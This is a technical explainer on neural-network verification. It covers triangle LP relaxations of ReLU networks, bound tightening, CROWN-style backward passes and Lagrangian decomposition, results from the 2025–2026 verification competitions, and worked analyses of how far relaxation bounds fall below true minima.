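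They then tested whether the improvement justifies the extra computing time. According to them, Planet builds its relaxation once and keeps it throughout the search. They wrote a verifier that also splits on neurons and uses triangles but recomputes every l and u for each case. It took 1.69 seconds per case on a sample of the aircraft properties, about 1,100 times as long as Planet's 0.0015 seconds. It still solved significantly more of the aircraft properties in the time allowed, because it needed far fewer cases.

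The team attributes this advantage to the rebuilt bounds, but the two verifiers differ in other ways. Theirs looks for counterexamples by testing random inputs in each case. Planet has no such search, and it solved none of the false aircraft properties. The two also use different LP solvers. On the shallow vehicle-collision network, where most tools finished in about 10 seconds, the verifier that rebuilt its bounds was much slower than the others.

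### Tighter bounds in an exact solver

The exact mixed-integer program has the same minimum for any valid bounds l and u, but tighter bounds can make the solver much faster, as Bunel and colleagues found in tests on the aircraft networks.

Grimstad and Andersson measured how long it took to tighten the bounds and how much time this saved. They trained networks to imitate quadratic functions, then minimised one network's output while holding another's at a fixed value. They computed the bounds l and u by interval arithmetic, by linear programs, or by mixed-integer programs that described all earlier layers exactly. They gave each mixed-integer program at most one second, and if it ran out of time they used the best bound the solver had proved. The table gives the average total time, including tightening, for five problems of each size, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem.

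| Inputs | ReLUs per network | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 0.48 s | 0.60 s | 4.01 s |
| 4 | 70 | 3.58 s | 2.05 s | 8.93 s |
| 5 | 110 | 204 s (4 solved) | 140 s (4 solved) | 109 s |
| 6 | 160 | 433 s (2 solved) | 301 s (3 solved) | 274 s |

The best method depends on the size of the network. On the smallest networks in the table, the solver finishes so quickly that tightening the bounds isn't worth the time. On the largest, it solved all five problems only with the bounds that took longest to compute, an average of 196 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the linear programs and 0.3 seconds for interval arithmetic.

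For the six-input networks, linear programs reduced the total width of the intervals from 48.2 to 13.4, and mixed-integer programs reduced it to 7.1. Very little of this reduction came from finding more neurons that are always off. Their share was 3.4 per cent with either interval arithmetic or linear programs, and 4.2 per cent with mixed-integer programs. The paper doesn't report how many neurons were always on, but smaller triangles for the neurons that remained unstable probably account for much of the benefit.

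Another of their experiments shows how depth affects the bounds. They used ten networks to model the wells and pipelines of an offshore oil field, and trained a shallow and a deep version of each. The pipeline networks had 100 ReLUs, in two layers of 50 for the shallow version and five layers of 20 for the deep one. Linear programs reduced the total width of the bounds from 2.9 to 2.0 in the shallow version, but from 13.4 to 4.1 in the deep one. Each total is the sum of the layers' average widths, so it is easier to compare the relative reductions, which were about a third for the shallow networks and more than two-thirds for the deep ones.

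For the full oil-field problem with the deep networks, the solver still found no feasible solution within an hour, whether the bounds came from interval arithmetic or linear programs. Mixed-integer programs that included the whole network and the limits on its output gave the tightest bounds possible. Computing them took 10,161 seconds, nearly three hours, after which the solver finished in 5 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds for each bound, tightening took 3,543 seconds and the solver took another 57.

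Tighter bounds didn't always make the solver faster. On the shallow version of the pipeline networks, one set of bounds was slightly tighter than another (total width 1.52 against 1.57). The solver finished in about 40 minutes with the looser set but failed to finish within an hour with the tighter one.

Nearly three hours of tightening is easier to justify when the bounds can be reused. Grimstad and Andersson suggest the method for problems that an operator solves repeatedly with small changes, as long as the bounds stay valid. A verifier can also reuse bounds when it checks several properties over one input box, but it has to compute new ones for a different reference image.

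## How is the bound computed on networks too large for an LP solver?

On large networks, instead of calling an LP solver, verifiers construct multipliers for the triangle relaxation by passing coefficients backwards through the network. By weak duality, any valid multipliers give a certified lower bound, so a verifier can start with rough values and improve them for as long as time allows.

### Where LP solvers become too slow

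There is no sharp limit on the size of network an LP solver can handle, because solving time also depends on the weights and the input box. In the 2020 tests by Bunel and colleagues, each linear program for the larger digit classifier took more than 2 seconds to solve, over ten times as long as for the version with about a quarter as many ReLUs.

At two seconds per linear program, checking 10,000 test images against nine rival labels each takes 90,000 programs and about 50 hours, not counting the time to compute the bounds l and u. Also tightening every neuron's bounds with linear programs would take nearly two hours per image, or about two years for all 10,000 images.

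Training a network to be verifiable is harder still, because the bound has to be recomputed as the weights change. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) aimed to do this, but considered it intractable to solve a linear program for every example and every rival label by standard methods. Networks have also grown since then. According to Ladner and colleagues, one image classifier in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

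Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up LP solvers less than they speed up neural networks. Most LP solvers aim for precise solutions and rely on sparse linear algebra, meaning calculations with matrices that are mostly zeros. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that GPUs don't easily speed up this kind of work.

### The dual as a backward pass

Consider one unstable neuron, and suppose that its post-activation h appears in the output with coefficient c. To bound c·h from below in terms of a, the dual attaches a nonnegative multiplier to each side of the triangle:

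- p to the upper limit h ≤ s(a − l), where s = u/(u − l)
- q to h ≥ a
- r to h ≥ 0.

For h to cancel, the multipliers must satisfy q + r − p = c. Then

c·h = q·h + r·h − p·h ≥ q·a − p·s(a − l).

If c is negative, the simplest choice is p = −c and q = r = 0. If c is positive, we can set p = 0 and divide c between q and r. Writing α for the share that goes to q leaves one free number per unstable neuron:

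c·h ≥ c·s(a − l) if c < 0,  c·h ≥ α·c·a if c ≥ 0, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

Once α is fixed, there is nothing left to solve. Let d⁽ⁱ⁾ be the list of coefficients on the pre-activations of layer i, and c⁽ⁱ⁾ the list of coefficients on its post-activations. The verifier then works from the output to the input:

1. Set d⁽ᴸ⁾ = 1, since f is the pre-activation of the last layer.
2. Compute c⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ by multiplying d⁽ⁱ⁾ by the transpose of the weight matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾.
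3. For each neuron in layer i − 1, set d = c if it is always on and d = 0 if it is always off. If it is unstable, set d = s·c for negative c and d = α·c otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only c⁽⁰⁾ remains, the coefficients on the inputs.

For a box with centre x̂ in which each input can move by ε, the lower bound on f is the sum of four terms:

- the biases, each multiplied by its neuron's coefficient d
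- −l·d for every unstable neuron with negative d, which is the offset of its upper line
- c⁽⁰⁾·x̂, the contribution of the centre
- −ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of c⁽⁰⁾, the most that moving within the box can subtract.

In the running example, both post-activations have coefficient −1, so each pre-activation receives −0.75. The biases add 4.6 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 3.1, and the offsets add −1.5. The coefficient on x1 is −1.5, and the two contributions to x2 cancel. Since the centre is 0 and ε = 1, the bound is 3.1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.1, the same as the LP optimum. The pass also reproduces the multipliers 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5 from the earlier certificate without a search.

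Wong and Kolter derived this form of the dual and pointed out that it is itself a network, nearly identical to the one backpropagation uses to compute gradients. Backpropagation multiplies a coefficient by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. The dual does the same for stable neurons, and multiplies by s or α for unstable ones.

They set α to s for every unstable neuron instead of tuning it. The multiplier is then the same for positive and negative coefficients, so the whole pass is linear. They use the same calculation to find l and u one layer at a time, treating each pre-activation in turn as the output.

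Training with this bound in the objective produced a digit classifier whose test error provably stays below 5.8 per cent when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. A method published around the same time could only guarantee an error below 35 per cent, but it was restricted to two-layer networks. Both figures come from networks trained to make the bound good, so they don't indicate how tight the bound is on an ordinary network.

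### One backward step in CROWN

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related bound-propagation methods, run the same recursion but choose the lower slopes differently. To see a step with both signs, take h1 − h2 in the running network. The coefficient of h2 is negative, so a large h2 makes the expression small, and the step uses the upper line h2 ≤ 0.75(a2 + 1). The coefficient of h1 is positive, so the step uses a lower line h1 ≥ α·a1. Substituting both gives

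h1 − h2 ≥ α(x1 + x2 + 1) − 0.75(x1 − x2 + 2) = (α − 0.75)x1 + (α + 0.75)x2 + α − 1.5.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is −2.25 − |α − 0.75|. With α = 0.75 the bound is −2.25, which is the optimum of the triangle relaxation. The true minimum is −2.

The slope α must lie between 0 and 1 because a steeper or falling line through the origin would rise above the ReLU's graph. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, allow any slope by shifting the line down until it lies below the function everywhere on [l, u]. For the ReLU, slopes from 0 to 1 need no shift. On [−1, 3], a slope of 1.2 needs a shift of 0.6, because at x = 3 the line reaches 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 and the ReLU is 3. The rule also works for curved activation functions such as GELU, which many language models use.

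The upper line needs no such choice, because the triangle's upper edge is already the tightest one possible.

A simpler expression shows how much the lower slope matters. Let x range over [−1, 1] and minimise 2·max(x, 0) − x, which equals |x| and so has a true minimum of 0. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so

2·max(x, 0) − x ≥ 2αx − x = (2α − 1)x ≥ −|2α − 1|.

Both α = 0 and α = 1 give −1, while α = 0.5 gives 0. The triangle relaxation also gives 0, because adding h ≥ x and h ≥ 0 yields 2h − x ≥ 0. Setting α = 0.5 gives these two inequalities equal weight.

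Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, describe DeepPoly's rule, which sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. That means 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller. A small area seems a sensible aim, but it takes no account of what the rest of the network does with the neuron. The table compares fixed slopes with the best one, using the neurons of the running example in the first three rows:

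| Expression to minimise | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = u/(u − l) | Best α | Triangle LP | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 − h2 | −3 | −2.5 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2 |
| h1 − x1/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2·max(x, 0) − x | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed rule is best in every row. In each of the first three rows, DeepPoly's rule gives α = 1 because u = 3 and l = −1, and its bound is below the LP optimum. For h1 − x1/2, the best slope is 0.5, which none of the rules gives.

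### Improving the slopes by gradient ascent

Since every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and raise the bound by gradient ascent. This method is called α-CROWN. In the one-input example the bound is −|2α − 1|, which rises at a rate of 2 while α is below 0.5. Starting at α = 0 and moving by 0.1 times the gradient gives

| Step | α | Lower bound |
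|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The third step overshoots the peak. Halving the step size then brings α to 0.5 and the bound to 0. The bound is a piecewise-linear function of α here, so ascent with a constant step size would jump back and forth across the peak. Stopping early would still give a valid bound.

The best α reaches the LP optimum for the same l and u if the limits l ≤ a ≤ u exclude nothing that the earlier layers' constraints allow. When the pre-activations of the last hidden layer are fixed, the LP is minimised by setting each post-activation with a negative coefficient to its upper line and each one with a positive coefficient to max(a, 0), which is the largest value of α·a for α between 0 and 1. The LP therefore minimises, over the pre-activations, the maximum over α of an expression that is linear in each. A standard minimax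 theorem allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped. For each fixed α, the remaining minimisation is the same kind of problem with one fewer hidden layer, so the argument repeats back to the input.

The condition matters when l and u come from a more accurate method than the relaxation. For example, we can add a second-layer neuron to the running network, with a = h1 + h2 − 3 and h = max(a, 0), and minimise −h. On actual inputs, a lies between −3 and 1. If the verifier knows these exact bounds, perhaps from a mixed-integer solver, the triangle's upper limit is h ≤ (a + 3)/4.

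The triangles in the first layer allow h1 + h2 to reach 4.5, and so a to reach 1.5. An LP solver also applies the new neuron's triangle, which keeps a at or below 1, and it returns −1, the true minimum. The backward pass uses only the upper line, so it gives

−h ≥ −(a + 3)/4 ≥ −(1.5 + 3)/4 = −1.125.

There is no α to tune here because every post-activation has a negative coefficient. Proving the bound of −1 requires a multiplier of 4/3 on the upper limit and 1/3 on h ≥ a at the same time, and the backward pass never uses that combination.

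According to Kern and colleagues, if a program has exactly one lower and one upper line for each neuron, both with fixed slopes, the backward pass gives the same bound as a standard LP solver under mild conditions. It is also significantly faster.

### Lagrangian decomposition

Lagrangian decomposition, which Bunel and colleagues applied to this linear program in 2020, can recover the missing 0.125. It makes two copies of each pre-activation, a′ for the value the previous layer produces and a″ for the value that enters the ReLU. Requiring a′ = a″ would leave the program unchanged, but the method drops this requirement and adds ρ(a″ − a′) to the objective, where the multiplier ρ can be positive or negative.

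The program then separates into small problems that share no variables, and the sum of their minima is a lower bound on f*. This holds for any ρ, because in a real run of the network the copies are equal and the added term is zero.

In the example, one problem is to minimise −ρ·a′ over the relaxed first layer, where a′ ranges from −3 to 1.5. The other is to minimise −h + ρ·a″ over the new neuron's triangle. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, so we only need to check (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

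| ρ | First-layer problem | Triangle problem | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −0.375 | −0.75 | −1.125 |
| 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.9 | −1.05 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.4 |

Setting ρ = 0.25 gives the same bound as the backward pass, and ρ = 0 gives the LP optimum. A verifier can therefore start from the multipliers of a backward pass and improve them.

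The difference between the copies determines which way to move ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the solution is a′ = 1.5 for the first-layer problem and a″ = 1 for the triangle problem. The bound changes at the rate a″ − a′ = −0.5 per unit of ρ, so reducing ρ raises the bound.

In a deeper network, the method splits the program at every layer. The input problem has a solution at a corner of the box, and each unstable neuron's problem has one at a corner of its triangle. A GPU can handle all the neurons of a layer at once, and no step needs an LP solver. With the best multipliers, the bound equals the LP optimum for the given l and u, even in cases like this one, where tuning α alone can't reach it. The method needs a multiplier for every hidden neuron in the layers it splits off, whereas α-CROWN needs slopes only for unstable neurons.

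### Optimising the neuron bounds as well

A verifier that computes l and u with backward passes can also improve the slopes used in those passes, instead of keeping l and u fixed while it improves its multipliers. Better slopes tighten l and u, which makes the triangles smaller, so the final bound can exceed the LP optimum for the original l and u.

In the one-input example, a = 2·max(x, 0) − x now enters a second ReLU, h = max(a, 0), and the output is f = a − h. (Always-on neurons can carry the parts of a forward to the output.) Since a = |x| is never negative, h = a and f is always 0.

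The upper line of the first ReLU gives u = 1. The lower bound l depends on the slope that the verifier used to compute it:

| Slope used for l | l | Triangle LP minimum of f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An LP solver given l = −1 would return −0.5 no matter how long it ran, because it treats l as a constant. Changing the slope from 0 to 0.5 shows that the second neuron is always on, which removes its triangle.

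In Le and colleagues' version of α-CROWN, the verifier begins with interval arithmetic. In each round, it then recomputes every layer's l and u using the current slopes, and changes the slopes in the direction that raises the bound on the output. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, the verifier resets it to the nearest endpoint. The team behind α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on this method, also describes optimising the bounds of the hidden layers and the output jointly.

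Joint optimisation can't give a tighter bound than a linear program whose l and u were also computed by linear programs at every layer. For given earlier bounds, an LP solver's l and u are at least as tight as those of a backward pass, and tighter l and u can't lower the final LP optimum. α-CROWN gives the tightest bounds of the three methods that Le and colleagues compare, ahead of interval arithmetic and DeepPoly. They call its bounds the tightest among incomplete verifiers, but layer-by-layer linear programs are also incomplete and never give looser bounds. α-CROWN takes a small fraction of the time, and its bound may come close to theirs.

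### What the backward passes cost

Each layer needs its own pass back to the input, so Kern and colleagues give the running time as order L² for L layers. The passes consist of matrix multiplications, which GPUs are best suited to.

One of the competition's digit classifiers has 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs. Interval arithmetic is enough for the first hidden layer, but computing upper and lower bounds for the other 1,500 neurons with linear programs could take 3,000 solver runs. Backward passes can do this in roughly a billion multiplications, and a modern GPU can perform trillions per second. Improving the slopes over T rounds multiplies the work by about T, but this is still far less computation than the linear programs need. This helps explain why the method that did best on Bunel and colleagues' digit classifiers solved a linear program only for the output.

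A GPU can also process many images or many cases of a split problem at once. But any method that adds up millions of rounded products has to account for the rounding error. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, propagates bounds differently from CROWN and can run on a GPU, but CEA claims floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

### First-order LP solvers on GPUs

Newer LP solvers, of which PDLP is the best known, avoid the sparse matrix factorizations that GPUs handle badly. PDLP keeps a value for every variable and a multiplier for every constraint, and alternates between lowering the objective and raising the multipliers of violated constraints. Each step only requires multiplying the constraint matrix by a vector, which a GPU does quickly.

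*An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) says researchers long thought first-order methods too inaccurate for general use, but it reports promising results for GPU versions of PDLP. NVIDIA's optimisation library cuOpt includes a GPU version of PDLP. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* still describes the best LP solvers as mostly CPU-based.

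Low accuracy matters less in verification than elsewhere, because a verifier can correct approximate multipliers with interval arithmetic and still get a valid bound. But bound propagation has the advantage of satisfying the dual constraints by construction, whereas a general solver has to approach them iteratively and doesn't use the network's layered structure. None of the tool descriptions in the 2026 competition mentions PDLP. The closest tool is n2v, a new verifier from Vanderbilt University that solves linear programs in batches with the open-source solver HiGHS.

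### What the leading verifiers use

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on linear bound propagation on GPUs, combined with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both times. The table shows seven of the thirteen entrants in the 2026 regular track, which had 3,373 problems:

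| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Methods include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | optimised slopes, branch and bound, cuts |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | optimised slopes, zonotopes, branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | zonotopes, branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | SAT-style search, LP solver |
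| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | star sets, zonotopes, LP solver |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | star sets, LP solver |

Zonotopes and star sets both describe the values that a layer can produce. A zonotope is a symmetric shape that a verifier can update with matrix operations, while a star set can include arbitrary linear constraints and usually needs an LP solver to find its limits. Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

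The two tools in the table that rely on star sets finished well below the leaders, but this isn't a controlled comparison of bounding methods. nnenum ran without a GPU and on only 13 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers also penalised nnenum heavily for 58 results that they counted as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

Some top-ranked verifiers still use LP and mixed-integer solvers. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi to solve linear programs. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN passes the exact mixed-integer program to a solver. The bounds l and u that tighten the program's big-M constants now come from α-CROWN's backward passes.

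SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, shows what bound propagation achieves without case splits. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the property. On an ordinary processor it proved 544 properties, about 27 per cent as many as the winner. The benchmarks probably understate how often a single bound is enough. For example, the team that proposed the vision-transformer problems had removed those that a plain CROWN-like method could easily prove.

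Branch and bound closes much of the remaining gap, but not all of it. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, all trained to make verification easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It ran out of time on 2,994 properties, about 5 per cent overall, and on 14 per cent for one of the wider networks.

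## How far below the true minimum can the bound fall?

The relaxation gap, f* minus the optimum of the relaxation, is 0.5 in the running example, but no constant bounds it for all networks. It can be in the thousands even if the network outputs 0 for every input, and a network with thousands of unstable neurons can have no gap at all. The size of the gap depends on how far each triangle rises above its ReLU and on the weights through which this excess reaches the output.

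### The excess at one neuron

At a given pre-activation a, the largest post-activation that the triangle allows exceeds the ReLU's value by

u(a − l)/(u − l) − max(a, 0).

This excess is 0 at a = l, rises in a straight line until a = 0, and falls in a straight line back to 0 at a = u. Its peak, at a = 0, is

E = −u·l/(u − l).

For both neurons in the running example, E = 0.75. At a = 2, the excess is only 0.25, the difference between 2.25 and 2.

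Rewriting the formula as 1/E = 1/u + 1/(−l) shows that E is always smaller than both u and −l. If the bounds are −r and r, E is r/2. If either bound is close to zero, so is E. With l = −0.1 and u = 3, E is about 0.097, so a neuron that is nearly stable adds little error even when its range is wide.

The lower constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a match the ReLU exactly, so only neurons that the minimisation pushes upwards can contribute to the gap.

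### A limit for one hidden layer

Suppose the network has one hidden layer and f = k + c1·h1 + c2·h2 + …, where k is a constant. The solver returns an input together with relaxed post-activations. Run the real network on that input. Its output there is at least f*, and it exceeds the relaxation's optimum only because of neurons with negative coefficients, each of which accounts for at most |c|·E. Therefore

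f* − (optimum of the relaxation) ≤ the sum of |c|·E over unstable neurons with c < 0.

In the running example this limit is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, three times the actual gap. Both excesses peak only at (−1, 0), but the relaxation's optimum lies along the edge x1 = 1, where the excesses add up to 0.5. A verifier can get the tighter limit of 0.5 with very little extra computation by running the network on the input the relaxation returns.

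Some networks reach the limit. Let x range over [−1, 1], let two separate neurons h1 and h2 both compute max(x, 0), and let f = h1 − h2, so f is always 0. The triangle relaxation has no constraint forcing h1 and h2 to be equal, so at x = 0 it allows h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. With output weights of 1,000 and −1,000, the bound is −500. Trained networks rarely contain exact copies, but neurons that respond to nearly the same feature should cause a similar error.

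Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness*, give a more complicated limit, which they also prove only for one hidden layer. They maximise c·h instead of minimising, so a positive coefficient now pushes a neuron upwards. Their proof compares two inputs, the one at which the relaxation is optimal and the one at which the real network is. Let ε be a number at least as large as the distance between them. Over that distance, neuron i's pre-activation can change by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights if ε limits the change in each coordinate. Let m be the smaller of ε‖w‖ and u. The relaxation error is then at most the sum of

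- c·u(m − l)/(u − l) for each neuron with c > 0
- |c|·m for each neuron with c < 0.

The first expression is the height of the triangle's upper line at a = m. It covers the case where the real neuron is off at one input while the relaxed neuron has pre-activation m at the other input. The second expression covers the case where the relaxed post-activation is lower than the real one because the two inputs differ.

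In the running example, maximising h1 + h2 gives c = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2 for both neurons:

| ε | m | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (both optima at the same input) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 (for example, the distance from (1, 0) to (1, 1)) | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2 (the width of the box) | 3 | 6 |

The true error is 0.5. A verifier doesn't know the true optimum in advance, so Anderson and colleagues apply the result using the diameter of the whole input set, which gives an error bound of 6 in this example. That guarantee is not much use here, because the bound from interval arithmetic is only 2 below the true minimum.

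The limit on the error holds without the terms that depend on ε. Setting ε = 0 reduces the formula to the sum of c·E over neurons with positive c, which is the simpler limit derived above with the signs reversed. This limit holds however far apart the two optima are, because its proof compares the relaxed and real networks at the same input. Anderson and colleagues use their limit to choose which neuron to split on, and in their experiments the simplified values, c·E for each neuron, worked as well as the full formula.

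### How errors grow with depth

In a deeper network, later weights multiply the errors of earlier layers. Tang's preliminary paper *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) analyses this for the parallelogram relaxation, which uses the triangle's upper line and a parallel line through the origin. It shows that the bound falls below the true minimum by at most the sum of |c|·E over the unstable neurons of all hidden layers, where c is the coefficient that a neuron's post-activation receives in the backward pass. The backward pass replaces each ReLU with a line that is never more than E away from it, and c measures how strongly that replacement affects the output.

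The triangle is never looser than the parallelogram for the same l and u, so Tang's sum also limits the triangle's gap. This limit is loose because it also counts neurons with positive coefficients, even though the triangle's lower sides, unlike the parallelogram's lower line, don't run below the ReLU.

Tang also describes a family of networks in which the error shrinks or grows exponentially with depth. Every layer has d neurons, every bias is zero, and every weight is 1/dᵖ. Each neuron adds up d equal errors and multiplies the sum by the weight, so the error changes by a factor of d¹⁻ᵖ per layer. For d = 100, the error shrinks tenfold per layer if p = 1.5 and grows tenfold if p = 0.5.

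All of this error comes from the first layer, where the parallelogram allows negative post-activations. In later layers every neuron is always on. The triangle requires h ≥ 0, and its minimum is exact on these networks. Tang's example therefore shows that the parallelogram's lower line can cause large errors, but it doesn't show that the triangle's own error can become very large. The lower line also explains why, in another of Tang's results, a backward pass that stops at an intermediate layer and uses interval ranges there can give a far better bound than one that continues to the input. The interval ranges exclude negative post-activations.

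The triangle's error can grow exponentially too. Consider a layer that receives a value v and returns

v + 4·max(v, 0) − 4·max(v, 0),

with a separate neuron for each maximum and an always-on neuron that carries v itself. The real layer returns v unchanged. If the verifier knows only that v lies between −r and r, each maximum has E = r/2, and at v = 0 the relaxed layer can return anything from −2r to 2r. The next layer then has to work with a range twice as wide. Starting from v between −1 and 1, the smallest outputs are:

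| Number of layers | Real network | Triangle, with l and u from linear programs | Triangle, with exact l and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −8 | −2 |
| 10 | −1 | −1,024 | −2 |

Nearly all of the error in the deep version comes from the pre-activation bounds, even though the verifier computed each of them with a linear program. With exact values of l and u, depth makes no difference in this example.

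### Networks with no gap

The relaxation is exact if every neuron is stable, but it can also be exact when many neurons are unstable. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira prove this for input-convex networks in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (August 2026). In these networks, the weights that carry hidden outputs forward are never negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. The weights on the inputs can have either sign, including those on extra connections that feed the inputs directly into later layers.

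The proof follows the values forward from a fixed input:

1. In the first hidden layer, every relaxed post-activation is at least the real one, because the triangle's lower sides are exact.
2. The next layer multiplies these values by weights that aren't negative, so its relaxed pre-activations are also at least the real ones.
3. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the relaxed post-activations of that layer are at least the real ones too.
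4. The same reasoning applies at each later layer, so the relaxed output is at least the real output.

The network's actual computation on any given input is a solution of the relaxation, so the smallest relaxed output at that input equals the network's output. This is true at every input, so the minimum over the whole box is also exact. Indicators may still take fractional values in the LP relaxation, but they can't lower the optimum.

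The argument fails at the second step if a weight is negative, because a post-activation that is too high can then make the next value too low. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira illustrate the difference with an ordinary network and an input-convex one, each with two hidden layers of four neurons and trained to approximate x² on [−2, 2]. They fixed the input at points 0.01 apart and minimised the relaxed output at each. The relaxed minimum fell well below the real output for the ordinary network, but matched it at every point for the input-convex network.

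For such a network, a verifier can check whether the output is ever below b with one linear program, apart from rounding. If the program's minimum is below b, the real network also outputs less than b at the input the solver returns. Checking that the output never exceeds b means minimising b minus the output, which puts a negative weight in the last layer, so the guarantee no longer applies. The result doesn't cover classifier robustness either, even if every score is convex, because the appended layer subtracts another class's score.

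On Soltanalian's Max-Cut network, the relaxation gives the exact minimum but can greatly overestimate the maximum. The network adds up |xi − xj| over the edges of a graph, with inputs between 0 and 1. All its weights after the first layer are positive, so the relaxation finds the true minimum, 0. For the maximum, the two triangles used for each |xi − xj| limit it only to 1, whatever the inputs are, so the relaxation's upper bound is the number of edges. With ten nodes that are all joined to each other, that bound is 45, while the true maximum is 25, reached by dividing the nodes into two groups of five.

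### Functions that no network makes exact

The gap depends on both the function and how the network computes it. The ten-layer network above only returns its input, and deleting its redundant neurons would remove the gap. This raises the question of which functions can be computed by at least one network whose triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum and maximum on every input box.

The triangle relaxation can give the exact minimum and maximum of any convex piecewise-linear function of one input over an interval. Such a function can be written as a linear function plus a sum of terms w·max(x − t, 0), where every w is positive and each t marks a bend in the graph. The minimum is exact because, with positive weights, the relaxation minimizes the output by setting each neuron to the lower edge of its triangle, which is the true ReLU value. For the maximum, each triangle's upper line joins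 the neuron's values at the two ends of the interval. Adding these lines, weighted by w, to the linear part gives the line that joins the function's values at the ends. A straight line is largest at an end, where this one equals the function, so the maximum is also exact. For example, |x| = 2·max(x, 0) − x, and on [−1, 1] the triangle relaxation gives the exact bounds 0 and 1, while interval arithmetic gives −1 and 3.

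With two inputs, the larger of x1 and x2 already causes trouble. A network can compute it as x2 + max(x1 − x2, 0). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle limits this to

x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

although the true maximum is 1. An extra neuron could cap the output at 1, which would repair the bound on this box. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the relaxation gives 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the cap has no effect. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no other design would succeed. Every ReLU network that computes this function has some box on which the triangle relaxation is inexact.

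Relaxing several neurons together removes some of these errors. Suppose a verifier could describe the smallest convex set containing all joint values of the inputs and the neurons in one layer. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound would be exact, because a linear output reaches its minimum over that set at values the network produces. In the example with two copies of the same neuron, every point in the set would satisfy h1 = h2.

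A second hidden layer can bring the gap back. Let x range over [−1, 1], let h1 = max(x, 0) and h2 = max(−x, 0), and let the second layer help to compute

f = |h1 − h2| − h1 − h2.

Since h1 − h2 = x and h1 + h2 = |x|, the output is always 0. But any convex set that contains the first layer's values at x = −1 and x = 1 also contains their average, x = 0 with h1 = h2 = 0.5. At that point f = −1, even if the verifier treats the second layer exactly. Removing this error would require describing both layers jointly.

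### The convex-barrier experiment

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much these errors matter on trained networks. They studied all methods that relax each layer's activation functions separately, including the linear programs and backward passes of the earlier sections.

The "optimal layer-wise convex relaxation" is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of one layer's activation functions, given bounds l and u on each neuron's input. For ReLUs, this set is given by the triangle relaxation at every neuron. "Optimal" refers to the single layer, not the whole network.

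They also proved that switching to the dual doesn't avoid the limit. One can attach multipliers to the equations of the exact network and maximise the resulting lower bound. For ReLU networks, the best value is the same as the optimum of the triangle relaxation, even though the multipliers are attached before anything is relaxed.

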